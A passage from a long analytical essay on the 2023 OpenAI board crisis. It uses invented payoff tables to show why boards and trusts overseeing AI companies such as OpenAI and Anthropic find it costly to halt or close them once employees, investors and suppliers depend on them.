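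On Saturday Microsoft's lawyers prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., with papers ready to file when the state registry opened on Monday. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later confirmed that the company had estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion.

That weekend the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic and making Amodei chief executive. Toner told a jury in 2026 that this was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to Lopatto (2026). Sutskever recalled that the talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles and that Toner had been the most supportive director. Toner denied arranging the call with Anthropic and disputed his account of the other directors' views, as Marketing AI Institute notes. Microsoft's veto over mergers was presumably one of the practical obstacles.

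OpenAI's executives also met the board and argued that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied that it would be consistent, and that she put it even more directly than that. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would have agreed with her, but that these were not among them.

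Taken as a threat, Toner's answer was the kind Schelling's theory recommends, because it implied that the board might prefer destroying the company to giving in. But it could frighten only people who expected to lose something if the company was destroyed, and Microsoft was about to offer the staff jobs. In their letter to the board, the employees cited the remark as a grievance, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023).

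On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who had been trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.

The letter reached the board on Monday 20 November. Its signatories called on every director to resign and warned that they "may choose to resign from OpenAI" and join Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone. More than 500 people had signed when FOX Business obtained the letter (*OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*), and the number passed 700, out of roughly 770 employees, the same day. Sutskever also switched sides and backed Altman's return. Fortune (2023) reported that Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, offered to match the pay of anyone who left. The investors Thrive,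 Khosla Ventures and Tiger Global were still trying to reinstate Altman, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, and Microsoft had signalled that it would not object.

Altman and Microsoft's leaders texted for much of Tuesday about who should sit on a new board. Nadella turned down one candidate, and Microsoft's chief technology officer gave another a "strong strong no". The deal came late that night, by then Wednesday 22 November in New York. Altman returned as chief executive, and D'Angelo stayed on as a director alongside Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and the economist Larry Summers. As concessions to the departing directors, neither Altman nor Brockman regained his board seat at first, and Altman accepted an investigation into the events behind his dismissal.

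### How Microsoft's offer changed the outcome

The employees could not overrule the board, so their power depended on whether they would really leave. The table gives invented payoffs for the choice they faced that weekend. The board's payoffs are measured relative to a successful dismissal.

| What happens | Staff | Board |
|---|---|---|
| The board takes Altman back | 10 | −5 |
| The board refuses and the staff stay | 4 | 0 |
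| The board refuses and the staff leave, each finding their own job | 2 | −20 |
| The board refuses and the staff move to Microsoft together | 7 | −20 |

If the board refused their demand and Microsoft had made no offer, employees would get 4 by staying and 2 by leaving. They would stay, so a board that understood this would ignore the letter. With the offer, leaving is worth 7, so they would leave. The board can then expect to lose 20 by refusing and 5 by giving way, so it gives way. The staff never have to move to Microsoft, and they prefer this outcome because they do best when Altman comes back.

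The offer also made it easier for employees to act together. Someone who resigns alone risks having colleagues stay behind, but Microsoft had promised everyone a job.

The staff had a financial reason to prefer Altman's return to either alternative. The share sale would have valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that it had been only weeks from completion. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, perhaps more. If employees had sold all $1 billion in equal amounts, each would have received about $1.3 million. The sale went ahead at the same valuation in February 2024, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024).

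Some employees admitted that the letter was partly a bargaining chip. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*, citing Business Insider interviews, quotes one who did not think Altman was the best chief executive as saying that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake". Others had different motives. According to a trial report reposted by SarkariForms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. So the 700 signatures don't show that everyone who signed thought the board was wrong about Altman.

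Microsoft's promise would have been expensive to keep. Microsoft estimated the cost at $25 billion, or more than $30 million for each OpenAI employee, because it included the unvested shares they would have given up. Nadella testified that he would have preferred not to hire them all. But he thought it would be worse if they went to competitors, which gave him a reason to go through with it. Courthouse News reports that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Elon Musk's xAI.

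That testimony came from a lawsuit in which Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused it of abandoning its charitable purpose. The jury ruled against him in May 2026. Luciano-Adams (2026) reports in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* that Toner said the job offers "changed the calculus for us" and made the employees' threat to leave much more credible. Nadella said he made the offers because employees were already planning to leave.

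Both had something to defend, since Toner was explaining why the board gave way and Microsoft was a defendant in the case, but their accounts fit together. Microsoft's chief technology officer wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to say they would resign. The offer made leaving much easier, though it did not create their wish to leave. Ifeng Technology (凤凰网科技, 2026) reported that Murati, who later founded a rival company, believes OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to bring Altman back.

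If the directors had held out, they would have lost the organisation and much of their influence over its research. Microsoft would have had most of the people, all of the computers and a licence to the existing technology. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that he had wanted Microsoft to have access to OpenAI's intellectual property because Microsoft depended so heavily on OpenAI. Moving the staff to Microsoft would have caused some delay, and employees who disliked its bureaucracy might have gone elsewhere. Still, s would have been close to 1, or above 1 if Campbell was right about Microsoft.

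### The board had not ordered a shutdown

The directors dismissed one person, named a replacement and expected the company to carry on. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the episode, and OpenAI's published summary says the firm found that the old board "did not anticipate that its actions would destabilize the Company". The directors came close to deciding whether to close the company only after the staff revolted, because refusing to give way would have emptied it of staff. They had to decide within days and had not planned for it.

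The board may also have had little danger to weigh against the loss. WilmerHale concluded that the board dismissed Altman because it no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. If so, the board lost far less than 30 by relenting. A board with evidence that a model might kill people would have had more reason to hold out, and more of the staff might have supported it.

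The review's conclusion is open to some doubt. The directors who commissioned it got their seats through the settlement, and Nadella had approved of them. WilmerHale examined more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, but OpenAI released only a summary. People who spoke to The New Yorker questioned how thorough the inquiry was. According to The Next Web, McCauley also told the jury that Altman had falsely claimed OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a product launch in India without a review by its safety board.

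The board's distrust of the chief executive is hard to separate from concern about safety, since directors who can't believe what he tells them can't judge whether the company is being careful. But even by McCauley's account, the board was not reacting to a particular model that it thought too dangerous to keep running.

The directors also explained themselves badly. They gave the public one vague phrase about candour, and Nadella testified that he could not get a clear answer in private either. Employees knew that the board had dismissed a popular leader weeks before they were due to sell their shares, but not why. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", but the board did not publish it.

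### Whether better preparation would have helped

The board may have failed because it was unprepared, and a more careful board might have won. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. He had relied heavily on what Murati told him without checking it with the other people involved, and had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. WilmerHale found that the board acted without a full inquiry, without warning important partners and without letting Altman answer its concerns.

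Better preparation could have changed several of the payoffs in the table. If the board had persuaded Thrive to complete the share sale whoever ran the company, staying under a new chief executive might have been worth 8 to the staff instead of 4. That is more than the 7 they could get at Microsoft, so their threat to leave would not have been credible. The board could also have waited until the sale was over, chosen an interim chief executive who supported its decision, and given employees enough evidence to judge the decision for themselves.

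However, preparing for the removal also risked alerting people who might oppose it. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had thought it impossible until several directors left the board. He kept his memo from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the directors' discussions disappear. Consulting Microsoft and Thrive beforehand would have warned two of the parties most likely to object. Better evidence might not have persuaded them anyway, because they had invested in a company they believed needed Altman.

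The directors were also under personal pressure. Toner later said that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). Independent legal advice, arranged in advance, might have made that easier to resist.

A better-prepared board could plausibly have made the dismissal last, but it would have been less likely to succeed in shutting the company down. After the dismissal, the board could have kept the staff by assuring them that their jobs were safe, their shares would keep their value and their research would continue. A board that is closing the company can't promise any of this. It would have to persuade employees to give up their work and most of their wealth while another firm was offering to preserve both.

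Employees can also restrain managers by threatening to leave. Some years before the crisis, OpenAI's executives discussed raising money by making governments compete to fund the company. They dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting, according to the investigation quoted by Mowshowitz. If most of OpenAI's researchers had believed in 2023 that a model was dangerous, their willingness to leave would have strengthened a board that wanted to stop it. Instead, it weakened the board because so many of them wanted to continue their work and had a single place where they could.

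*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) argues that the directors nearly wiped out OpenAI and its investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Altman came back, all but one of the directors who had dismissed him left the board, and the researchers who seemed most concerned about safety eventually left to start ventures that could compete with OpenAI. But Fried told Gioino for *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026) that he was judging in retrospect and did not think the directors had necessarily done the wrong thing.

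Some of those researchers might have left anyway. But the risk Fried and Reiter describe adds to K, because an overseer that uses its power and loses may also lose its seat and its influence over later decisions.

### When rivals can do the same work

Even if no employee joins another firm, the danger may remain after a shutdown because other companies may already be building similar systems. Fried and Reiter argue that mission-minded overseers at one or two AI companies will do society little good, because "unguarded" firms will rush to take the profitable opportunities that the guarded ones give up.

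How much this weakens the case for a shutdown depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose three companies each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster through their own carelessness. The chance of at least one disaster is about 27%, and closing one company lowers it to 19%. But if the closed company's staff and customers moved to the other two and raised their risk to 14% each, the total would rise back to about 26%.

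The argument is stronger when the danger comes from a capability that every leading developer will soon reach. A model that can design a new pathogen is dangerous whichever company trains it first. If a rival will have an equally dangerous model a year later, closing the first company only delays the danger by a year.

A postponement can still be worthwhile. In the earlier example, the loss of 30 was a 10% chance of losing 300. Suppose a year's delay gave researchers time to develop better safeguards, or governments time to require them, and this cut the chance to 6%. The expected loss would fall from 30 to 18, so the shutdown would be worthwhile for an overseer whose K was below 12.

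Closing a company would also take its computing power out of use for a time. A large training run needs thousands of working chips under one operator, and new tenants would need time to set up their own systems. But while rivals were short of chips, they would probably compete to rent the company's, so the interruption would probably be temporary unless the overseer or a government could keep the equipment idle.

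The alarm might have more effect than the delay or the lost computing power. A warning from a company that goes on selling its product is easy to dismiss as marketing. If a board destroyed a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars to make its point, governments and employees at rival firms would have reason to take it seriously. Regulators could then look for the same danger in other companies' models, and one closure might lead to restrictions on the whole industry.

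For that to happen, people would have to know what the board had found. OpenAI's directors caused a lot of alarm in November 2023, but almost none of it was about AI. They had published no evidence of danger, and the public saw a dispute over who should run the company.

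## How dependence on investors and partners wears the power down

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, they were not responding to a particular dangerous model. If evidence of one had appeared in 2026, closing the company would have hurt far more people than in 2023, because OpenAI had since taken money from many more investors and signed contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The third premise of the argument against shutdown threats is that companies usually become this entangled before the power is needed, so using it would hurt the oversight body more than relenting would.

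### A power that expires before anyone needs it

Suppose K, the overseer's loss from a shutdown, is 10 when a company starts and doubles every year. The company's work will eventually cause a loss of 30 unless the overseer shuts the company down, but evidence of this appears only in year 3.

| Year | K | Loss from relenting | Is closing the company worthwhile? | Is there evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
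| 0 | 10 | 30 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 20 | 30 | Yes | No |
| 2 | 40 | 30 | No | No |
| 3 | 80 | 30 | No | Yes |

The overseer had good reason to use its power only in years 0 and 1, but nobody knew about the danger then. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the same dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The effects of a technology are hard to foresee while it is still easy to change, and by the time they are obvious, changing it has become expensive.

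In the early years the overseer could act only on suspicion. In year 0 it would do better to close the company if it thought the danger was more than one-third likely to be real, and in year 1 if more than two-thirds. Waiting for evidence gains it nothing in this example, because it will relent in year 3 whatever it learns. Normally, waiting would help it avoid closing a harmless company. An overseer who thinks the danger is 50% likely to be real should therefore close the company in year 0 and lose 10, rather than relent and lose 15 on average. Few boards would do that to a promising young company, and half the time they would be closing a harmless one.

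The result depends on the numbers. If the loss from a shutdown, K, starts at K₀ and doubles yearly, and relenting would lose the overseer L, the power is worth using for log₂(L/K₀) years. In this example that is about 1.6 years, so a warning in year 1 would have arrived in time. Doubling L adds only one year, as does halving K₀. If L were 300, the power would stay usable for nearly five years. With L at 30, the overseer would act in year 3 only if something had cut K from 80 to below 30, or if K had grown by less than about 44% a year from the start.

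A smaller loss from shutdown would also make it sensible to wait. If K were only 15 in year 3, the overseer who began with even odds that the danger was real could wait for the evidence and close the company only if it was. Its average loss would be 7.5, compared with 10 if it closed the company at once.

The model also assumes that the danger stays the same size while the company grows. If the danger doubled every year too, an overseer who would act in year 0 would act in any later year. It is plausible that the danger grows with the company when harms spread through its products, since more customers mean more victims, but less plausible for a laboratory accident, which could be just as bad at a company with few customers.

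Outside investment can weaken an overseer by giving more people something to lose from a shutdown. Investors may also refuse to fund the company unless the overseer gives up some of its power, and the overseer may come to own part of the company it is supposed to restrain.

### Who would lose if Anthropic closed

Anthropic's obligations have grown much faster than K does in the model. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) found that the company's fixed or minimum purchase commitments rose from $54.6 billion to about $265.6 billion in the first half of 2026. Leases it had signed but not yet started rose from about $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion.

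Reports of the total vary because they count different things. The $417 billion Hoffman and colleagues found in the October prospectus covers leases. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) added an estimate for chips that Anthropic expects to use between 2028 and 2031. Mowshowitz put all the computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which had left its own total blank, added the figure in November and then raised it slightly.

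| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $417 billion | Leases of computing equipment and infrastructure |
| $542–567 billion | The $417 billion plus $125–150 billion of later capacity |
| About $800 billion | All computing commitments, as estimated in October |
| $900.9 billion | All purchase and lease obligations, as filed on 10 November |

None of these figures is an estimate of K, because the payments stretch to 2045 and a supplier that lost Anthropic as a customer would also save the cost of serving it. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the total is conditional or open to cancellation. For example, either side can end Anthropic's deal with SpaceX on 90 days' notice after an initial period. But *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2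 billion whether or not it uses their computers. It can escape those payments only in narrow circumstances, such as a serious breach by the supplier.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes what would happen if Anthropic stopped paying for a large group of Google-designed chips. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, could take over the lease or arrange a sale. Lenders would receive the proceeds in order of priority. Broadcom would then cover most of any shortfall on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion, but would not cover losses on the other $4.5 billion.

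The interest rates give a rough idea of how likely lenders think a default is. Unprotected lenders receive 8.5% a year, and most protected ones receive 5.75%. The difference would compensate the unprotected lenders for a default risk of about 2.5% a year if they expected to lose everything in a default, or nearly 5% if they expected to recover half their money. A shutdown by an overseer is only one possible cause of default, so these lenders can't think it very likely. But they may expect Anthropic to obey its overseers, in which case the low rate is little evidence of what would happen if it didn't.

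Closing Anthropic would also cause losses for people who never lent it money. Five data-centre projects for Anthropic have raised about $15.2 billion of debt, and Google has agreed to cover part of the losses if the firm that rents the buildings stops paying. Some power arrangements run for 20 years, four times as long as the chip leases. Global Data Center Hub points out that lenders can fall back on the chips if a chip lease fails, but they have no similar protection for a gas plant built for Anthropic's data centres. Anthropic has also promised to cover increases in household electricity prices caused by its data centres. If Anthropic closed, local governments and utilities might have to decide who would pay instead.

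Customers may be easier to protect. More than 11,900 of them each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over twelve months (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). But many of their contracts let them leave at little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), so those customers could switch to a rival.

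The commitments would also make it harder to keep Anthropic's model weights off the market after dissolution, because suppliers could claim far more than the company has in the bank. If a company with few debts destroyed its weights, the loss would fall on its shareholders, but if it owed hundreds of billions of dollars, its creditors would be counting on the weights for repayment.

Rijo also found a new warning in the prospectus that Anthropic may "imminently" reach a threshold in its own safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Crossing that threshold wouldn't prove that anyone was in danger. But Anthropic gave the warning in the same filing in which it first put its commitments at almost $900 billion, so a shutdown had already become very expensive by then.

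### Suppliers that are also shareholders

Many of the companies that sell to Anthropic also own part of it. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it announced that seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, had bought another $26 billion of stock privately (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%.

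Google would therefore have good reason to oppose a shutdown, even though it sells competing models and would gain some of Anthropic's customers. Its stake was worth about $200 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation given in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). If Anthropic closed, Google would lose most of that, along with a customer that has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion, and might have to make payments on the data centres. Broadcom's ties to Anthropic are even more complicated. It supplies equipment to Anthropic, backs the debt that paid for some of it, has offered to lend Anthropic money for the rent, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares.

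This kind of financing is often called circular, because money a supplier invests in an AI company comes back as payment for chips or computing. It is not necessarily wasteful, since Anthropic also has real customers and $17 billion of revenue in a quarter. But it means one closure could reduce a supplier's sales, the value of its investments and its ability to borrow at the same time.

The Bank of England warned about these connections in November 2026. It expected the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds that year, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The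 Bank put the cloud companies' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, including debt, leases, guarantees and other promises. This is the most they could have to pay, and the Bank did not predict a loss of that size.

The Bank was concerned about financial stability and did not discuss closing an AI company for safety reasons. But an attorney general who proposed to close one would probably hear the same warning, and would find it hard to judge because it is unclear who owes what. If even a central bank has trouble tracing those debts, a foundation with a few part-time directors could hardly prove that the damage would be small.

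OpenAI has similar ties. In November 2025 Altman put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, and OpenAI, as a private company, does not have to publish which payments it could cancel. Its 2025 contracts included about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. OpenAI expects to share the cost of Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre plan, with SoftBank, Oracle and the investor MGX, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

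Ownership between OpenAI and its chip suppliers runs in both directions. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, which runs its models on Nvidia's chips. AMD, a rival chipmaker, gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, if OpenAI installed enough AMD chips and AMD's share price rose far enough. Closing OpenAI would hurt AMD's shareholders, even those who never thought of themselves as OpenAI investors.

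### When funders ask for a weaker overseer

A funder can also demand changes to the oversight body before it pays. Fried and Reiter describe the usual criticism of overseers like OpenAI's nonprofit, which is that they will do too little because the company has to satisfy investors, business partners, founders and employees who own shares. OpenAI's restructuring in 2024 and 2025 is the clearest test of this criticism, because investors stated what they wanted and how much money depended on it.

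Under OpenAI's 2019 structure, any profit above the caps on investors' returns would go to the nonprofit. In October 2024 the company raised $6.6 billion from investors who, according to news reports, could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years.

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI's board published a plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business, which would become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit would receive a large holding of those shares and spend its wealth on charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI said that it needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors providing that much wanted ordinary shares and a simpler structure.

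In March 2025, SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. The total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by 31 December. The board had published its restructuring plan three months earlier, so SoftBank's condition did not cause it. But abandoning the restructuring or missing the deadline could now cost OpenAI $20 billion.

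The nonprofit's control was also worth a lot of money, which made it hard to give up cheaply. In February 2025, a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The board rejected the offer, but anyone reviewing the restructuring could then ask whether OpenAI's own investors were giving the nonprofit at least that much.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California were responsible for that review. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Its chair, Bret Taylor, said the board decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. OpenAI also needed an agreement with Microsoft, and the restructuring took effect on 28 October.

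| | Before | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | Nonprofit | The business's own board | Nonprofit |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | Everything above the caps | Shares, amount undecided | 26% of the shares and a right to more |

The investors got the uncapped returns they wanted but not the end of nonprofit control. SoftBank still paid in full by the end of December. Perhaps it had always cared mainly about returns, or perhaps it accepted the nonprofit's control because, after November 2023, it thought the nonprofit was unlikely to use its power against the business again. Investors who expected the foundation to close the company would probably not have put in $40 billion at any ordinary price.

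Fried and Reiter attribute the limited change to OpenAI having started as a nonprofit, which made its overseers hard to get rid of. The attorneys general did not need OpenAI's money, and refusing to approve the plan would have been much easier for them than closing the company. A private trust at an ordinary company would have had no one like them to defend it. The company's founders and investors could have rewritten the trust's powers whenever they had enough votes, and the public might never have learned what a funder had asked for.

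The case supports the third premise only in part. Funders pressured the oversight body, and the company's own board proposed to give in. But the legal power survived because other overseers, who were less dependent on the company, had to approve the change. The nonprofit kept its control after the restructuring and gained a much clearer financial interest in the company's success.

### When the overseer owns part of the company

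The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, held about 26% of the business, worth about $130 billion, when the restructuring took effect. The foundation also received a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's latest target for its private valuation is $1.25 trillion. At that valuation, a 26% stake would be worth $325 billion, though new share sales may have reduced the foundation's percentage.

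The foundation would lose nearly all of this wealth by closing the company. Its directors could find that hard to accept without being greedy, because the foundation has promised to spend $25 billion on health research and making society more resilient to AI. A director who believed in that work could conclude that a shutdown would sacrifice medical treatments to prevent an uncertain disaster. Suppose K, the foundation's loss from a shutdown, would otherwise be 20, less than the 30 it would lose by relenting. If the directors valued the lost grants at 15, K would rise to 35 and they would relent.

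The same stake could make the foundation more careful in some cases. A disaster that bankrupted OpenAI would also destroy the foundation's wealth, so the foundation has a financial reason to prevent one. But it has no such reason to prevent a disaster that hurts the public and leaves the company profitable. And if the company faced a 10% chance of ruin, a foundation concerned only with its wealth would accept that risk rather than destroy the company for certain.

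The foundation already had this conflict before 2025, because it was entitled to all profits above the investors' caps and so stood to gain from OpenAI's success. But those profits were distant and uncertain. The foundation now holds shares, whose price rises with every successful sale of stock, so directors can see what a shutdown would cost it.

The two boards also overlap. When the restructuring took effect, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the board of the business. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the safety committee and could attend the business board's meetings as an observer. A director who had approved a $300 billion computing contract for the business might later have to decide, for the foundation, that the business should never have signed it. Most people find it hard to reverse their own decisions, and these directors would have to do so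 in front of colleagues who had voted the same way.

The overlap has an advantage, because directors who sit on both boards of OpenAI learn about the company's plans early, when a shutdown or a smaller intervention would cost less. In the timing model, moving the warning from year 3 to year 1 would be enough to make the overseer act. By contrast, the FDIC had its own powers over Washington Mutual but needed the main regulator's permission to see the bank's records. An entirely separate board might be more willing to act but would probably hear about the danger later.

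Ben & Jerry's shows that overseers can stay willing to act for a long time. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies created a board with a majority of independent directors, who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For about two decades, the board and Unilever settled disagreements in private. In July 2021, the directors announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would stop licensing its ice cream to its Israeli partner.

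Fried and Reiter recount that the dispute cost Unilever billions of dollars of market value, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. Ben & Jerry's directors acted even though Unilever's investors bore nearly all of the loss. This is evidence against the idea that an overseer must grow timid as its company becomes more entangled with investors. The directors answered to nobody, so Unilever's losses added little to their K. Fried and Reiter conclude that such overseers may do too much as well as too little.

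The directors still failed, because Unilever controlled operations and in 2022 gave the Israeli partner everything it needed to go on selling the ice cream permanently. They had also tried to end only one licence, a much smaller step than closing a company. But their independence made them willing to use a power that a board with a 26% stake in Unilever might not have used.

### Dependence runs both ways

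A company that needs other people's money has to keep those people satisfied, and an overseer can take advantage of that. For example, OpenAI stood to lose $20 billion from SoftBank if it didn't restructure by the end of 2025. This condition put pressure on the nonprofit to restructure, but it also meant that OpenAI needed the attorneys general to let the restructuring go ahead in time. They had little to lose by delaying, while every month of delay brought OpenAI closer to the deadline. If OpenAI had already had the money, it could have sustained a long fight in court.

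An overseer can have similar leverage whenever a company is about to raise money. New investors will want to know why a safety committee has objected to a model, and may offer a lower price or wait for an answer. The overseer only has to make its objection public or refuse a consent that the investors require, without threatening a shutdown. This works best against a company that is short of cash and has several funding rounds ahead of it.

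Anthropic is no longer short of cash. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to Sean. Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales in November. The total is about $249 billion, or three and a half times the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year after September. An overseer who could only block the next sale of shares would have little power over the company for some time.

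The reserves would eventually run out without customers. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments before the end of 2030. Its cash covers only a little over half of that, so the rest must come from revenue or new investors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company has to order computers years before it knows how much they will earn, and that it plans for growth near the bottom tenth of its forecasts. That plan may protect the company if sales disappoint, but a government order to stop selling would be a different risk.

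Fixed payments could make even a temporary order dangerous to a company with little cash. If a regulator suspended its sales for six months, the company would still owe its suppliers and might go bankrupt before the suspension ended. A regulator that wanted only a pause might hesitate to order one, because it could turn into a shutdown.

Large reserves reduce that risk. In a six-month pause, Anthropic would lose about $34 billion of revenue at its third-quarter rate and still owe about $35 billion on its computing contracts. It could pay those bills from its reserves, although some customers might never return. The cash that helps Anthropic resist a threat to its funding would also help it survive a pause, so an overseer should find it easier to order one.

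## The powers now held inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic has enough cash to survive a pause of several months. Within the company, the board has the power to order one, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board's members. At OpenAI, the foundation appoints the whole board. Neither the trust nor the foundation can dissolve its company alone. But a board doesn't need stockholders' approval to order managers to stop training and selling models, so an overseer with enough loyal directors could halt the business without dissolving the company.

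### What each overseer can do

| Power | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Block a release | Yes, through its Safety and Security Committee | Only when company policy requires the Trust to approve a Risk Report |
| Remove directors | All of them | The four it elects |
| Veto a transaction | Yes, for mergers and sales of material assets | Before the flotation, notice of some deals, which its directors could then oppose |
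| Cap growth or halt the business | Through the directors it appoints | Through the directors it elects, if all four agree |
| Dissolve the company | Only with other stockholders' votes | Only with the co-founders' votes |

The OpenAI Foundation has the stronger legal position. Its committee can hold back a new model, and the directors of the business may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. Those directors could therefore order a wider halt without weighing the stockholders' losses. The foundation might not have to replace any of them to get a halt, since all but one of its own directors also sat on the board of the business after the restructuring.

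The foundation would need other shareholders' votes to dissolve OpenAI. It held about 26% of the shares after the restructuring, and Microsoft held about 27%. If each share carries one vote, the foundation would have to win over either Microsoft or about a third of the votes it doesn't hold. Later share sales have probably reduced both stakes.

The Trust's majority on Anthropic's board, four seats out of seven, is less secure than it looks. Zinner and Sharma (2026) note in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that one of the four seats has an additional approval requirement. If someone outside the Trust can withhold that approval, the trustees freely choose only three directors, one short of a majority.

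An empty seat has the same effect. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the charter before the flotation, found that the Trust had filled only three of its four seats by early October and that the fourth had been vacant since May. Under that charter the chief executive, Dario Amodei, normally broke ties, so he would have decided if the Trust's three directors had voted to stop a model and the other three had disagreed. The Trust's directors could not have proposed dissolution on their own, because that takes a majority of the whole board.

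The trustees also can't tell their directors how to vote. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under Anthropic's prospectus, they have no authority over daily management and strategy. They can advise directors and replace them. Trustees who wanted a halt would therefore have to persuade four directors who may have spent years approving the company's plans, or replace them.

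### How they have used these powers

OpenAI's overseers have tested their powers more openly than Anthropic's. The old nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive in 2023 but had to take him back. The safety committee has since asked for two delays and met no resistance.

The Trust's most visible work has been choosing people. Its directors in October were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, who has run the drug company Novartis. The trustees choose one another too, by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names the current four:

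- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security

A fifth position is vacant. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. People with these careers may be hard to intimidate, and Bernanke made decisions during a financial crisis. But none of the four is known mainly for work on AI, so they would depend on others to tell them how dangerous a model was.

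The Trust also reportedly had a role in limiting the release of Anthropic's Mythos model. If the trustees and managers agreed about Mythos, we can learn little from the episode about what would happen if they disagreed. Limiting one model left the rest of the business running, so it was a much smaller step than halting the whole company.

### Whether the Trust has a veto

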